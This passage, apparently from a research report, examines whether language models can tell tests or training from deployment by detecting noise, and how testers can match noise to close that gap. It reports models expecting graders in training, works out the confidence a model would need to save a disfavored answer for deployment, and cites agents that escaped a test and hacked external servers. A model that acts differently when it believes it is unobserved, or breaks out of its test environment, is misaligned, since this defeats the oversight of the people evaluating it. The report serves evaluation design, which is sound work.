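An experiment on noise could easily repeat the mistake that Devbunova identified. If every noisy session in the data were a chat and every clean one a benchmark question, a probe that appeared to detect noise might only be detecting multiple-choice options. Researchers would need noisy and clean versions of both chats and benchmark questions to tell whether the probe was detecting noise or format.

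### Why correlated clues do not multiply

It is tempting to multiply the ratio for noise by the ratio for the text. This is correct only if the two clues are independent within deployment and within testing. The general rule is

LR(text and noise) = LR(text) × LR(noise, given the text),

and the last factor can be very different from the ratio for noise alone.

Suppose prompts look realistic in 90% of deployed sessions and 10% of tests, while noise is present in every deployed session and 10% of tests. A realistic prompt is then 9 times as likely in deployment as in a test, and noise, if the model detects it perfectly, is 10 times as likely. If the two clues are independent, a session with both is 90 times as likely in deployment, and a model that started from even odds would be 99% confident that it is deployed. But testers may have made that 10% of tests realistic by running them through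 the production service, which also adds the noise. A session with both clues is then only 9 times as likely in deployment, and the model's confidence should be 90%, the same as with the realistic prompt alone.

The product can also be too low. If testers put noise in one tenth of the tests and realistic prompts in a different tenth, no test has both, and a model that found both could be certain that it was deployed. Testers who can add noise to only some tests should therefore add it to the most realistic ones.

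Noise also matters most in those tests. If the text makes a test 50 times as likely as deployment, and independent noise favors deployment by a ratio of 7.6, a test is still more than six times as likely. In a good replay of a real session, the text might leave the odds nearly even, and the same noise would then make deployment roughly 7.6 times as likely as a test. OpenAI's replays may be close to this point. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time.

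### Recognizing training

Developers have begun to report on training awareness as well as evaluation awareness. In its June card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", based on a different version of the model from the one it released. In some coding tasks used for training, the model's activations often indicated that it expected a grader, even though its written reasoning rarely mentioned one. The researchers found few such signs in transcripts of internal use.

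The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader during training tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell, but its solutions stayed much the same. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like deployment reduced the same habits but only modestly reduced signs that the model expected a grader, so other features of the prompts must matter too. These experiments link recognizing a setting to behaving differently in it, but only for superficial habits. They are not evidence about noise, because the researchers changed only prompts, tools and internal representations.

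Later reports are similar. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of the long agentic coding episodes, though no prompt mentioned one. The rate stayed fairly constant during training. In environments meant to teach good conduct, it was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

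OpenAI's researchers doubt that models always have a definite belief about their setting. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an early version of o3 that reasoned more about rewards and monitoring as training went on, and sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. In alignment tests, the share of samples with explicit suspicion of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. In real traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. None of those samples showed awareness of being deployed.

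### The argument for conditional behavior

As Fornasiere and colleagues argue, a model able to recognize training has an incentive to save the answer it favors for deployment. To calculate how confident it would have to be, let p be the probability of deployment, G the gain from giving the favored answer there, and C the loss from the update if the model gives it in training. The favored answer is worth giving when pG > (1 − p)C, or when the odds of deployment exceed C/G. If the loss is 20 times the gain, the model needs odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence. Starting from even odds, strong noise alone raises them only to 7.6 to 1. An independent clue worth 3 to 1 would bring the total to about 23 to 1, just over the threshold. A fairly weak signal can therefore matter if other evidence has already brought the model close to the threshold.

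The argument assumes that the model still favors an answer that training has not rewarded, although training tends to change what a model favors. It also assumes that the model represents in some usable form that updates will affect its later behavior, gives that behavior some weight, and can keep the two policies separate. Training could produce a conditional policy without any such calculation, but only if the training data rewarded different behavior in different conditions.

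A model that relied on dropout alone would also be fairly easy to catch. Dropout is normally off in tests too, so the model would treat a test as deployment and show its unrewarded behavior there.

There are further reasons to doubt that noise matters much for current language models. No experiment has shown a model changing its behavior because it detected noise. A model isn't told that noisy sessions are deployment, so it would have to infer the connection from general knowledge about how companies run models. It can also recognize most tests from their text alone.

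These objections are strong for today's tests but weaker for the better tests that developers are trying to build. They do not apply to planted triggers, which do not require the model to make such an inference.

A model can behave badly even when it recognizes a test. Fornasiere and colleagues cite an incident in which an OpenAI model's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face's servers while reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader. If models learned to associate noise-free activations with tests, they might act just as recklessly in a real service that runs without noise.

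### Four ways to handle the noise

Developers can match the noise in their tests to the noise in deployment, add noise to a random share of tests, fix its seed, or use no noise.

| Option | Main cost | Observer it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Matched noise | More computing in tests, and some privacy budget if they use real records | The model, including one with a planted trigger |
| Noise in a random share of tests | Less extra computing, but the clean tests stay recognizable | The model, in part |
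| Fixed seed | The certificate, and the privacy guarantee if anyone learns the seed | A user who repeats queries |
| No noise | Whatever protection the noise gave | The model and outside users |

Adding the same noise in testing as in deployment doesn't change the deployed system, so the system keeps its accuracy, privacy and certification. Testers have to know the production settings, use fresh, secret seeds, and repeat their work when the settings change. If a database adds noise for privacy, they can test with invented records, which use none of the real privacy budget.

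Testers can also add noise to a random share of tests to measure how it changes behavior. Because chance decides which tests are noisy, any systematic difference in behavior between the two groups must come from the noise. The model might recognize the noise as a sign of deployment, or the noise might simply damage its performance, but deployed users would experience the difference in either case. Small differences take many tests to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 sessions in each group.

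A fixed seed hides the noise only from users who repeat queries, as with the smoothed classifier, and leaves the model's own view unchanged.

Running a model without noise removes the signal and usually improves accuracy, but it also gives up the protection the noise provides. The choice depends on how much that protection matters. A hospital's patient counts need privacy noise regardless of what the noise reveals. Noise that defends an image model against an attack nobody can carry out usually lowers accuracy for no benefit. Rounding differences remain under all four options unless engineers also match the hardware and software.

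### A smoothed medical image classifier

A hospital might use a smoothed classifier to sort patients' skin photographs into urgent and routine cases. A single image contains enough information to detect smoothing noise almost perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is close to a/b, and tests on clean photographs would miss a planted trigger, as in the road-sign example.

The obvious remedy is to test with the same noise used in deployment, which adds little time to ordinary testing. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, labeling 2,000 photographs with 100 noisy copies of each takes five minutes. Certifying all 2,000 photographs takes about 61 hours, but the hospital could certify a random 200 in about six hours.

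The base classifier handles each image separately, so testers can run every photograph both with and without noise instead of splitting them into groups. If the classifier missed 10 of 200 urgent cases without noise and 30 with it, the hospital would have to act whatever the cause. To find the cause, testers could run the same noisy photographs through an independently trained classifier. If that one missed only 12, the problem would be the first classifier rather than the noise.

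The hospital should also ask whether it needs the noise. A certificate covers small changes to color values, not a misleading camera angle or a photograph of someone else's skin. If staff take the pictures on the hospital's equipment, an attacker would have to break into its network to tamper with them, and removing the noise would probably help more patients than the certificate would. If patients upload the pictures, tampering is easier and the certificate is more useful, but the hospital still has to weigh it against any urgent cases the model misses because of the noise.

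Doctors may want the same photograph to get the same answer every time. A fixed seed would achieve this but invalidate the certificate. Storing the first answer in the patient's record gives doctors the same consistency and leaves the noise random.

### A language model service

A company that runs a coding assistant has more signals to manage, most of them in the text. The assistant's system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders can all differ between tests and real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues copied these from real coding products into their simulated tests. The share of comparisons in which the tested model rated the test as more realistic than a real session rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5.

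Their other method has the tested model criticize each of the auditor's messages and choose the most realistic revision. On a broader set of scenarios, this raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. It takes about as much compute as letting the auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30. It also made the tests drift from what they were supposed to measure, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms seldom took the test's purpose into account.

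Matched noise has no such side effect because it does not change the scenario. If the company sends its tests through the production service, the tests automatically run with the same temperature, numerical precision, software and hardware as real use. The main drawback is that tests have to be repeated, and averaging over ten sampled runs per task takes ten times as much computing as a single run.

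Adding new noise to the activations is harder to justify. If the company wanted it as a defense, or to hide which hardware it uses, it would need evidence that the benefit exceeds the loss in quality. It would also have to include the noise in every safety test. Where the assistant queries a database with privacy noise, the company should keep that noise and use noise with the same ε in the test database.

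Outside debugging, a fixed seed would mostly be a nuisance, because a customer who asked for another attempt would get the same text.

If the budget is limited, the company should start by replaying real tasks through the production system, which reproduces much of the text and noise of deployment at once. Adding noise to an obviously artificial test would do little, since the model could recognize the test from its first few lines.
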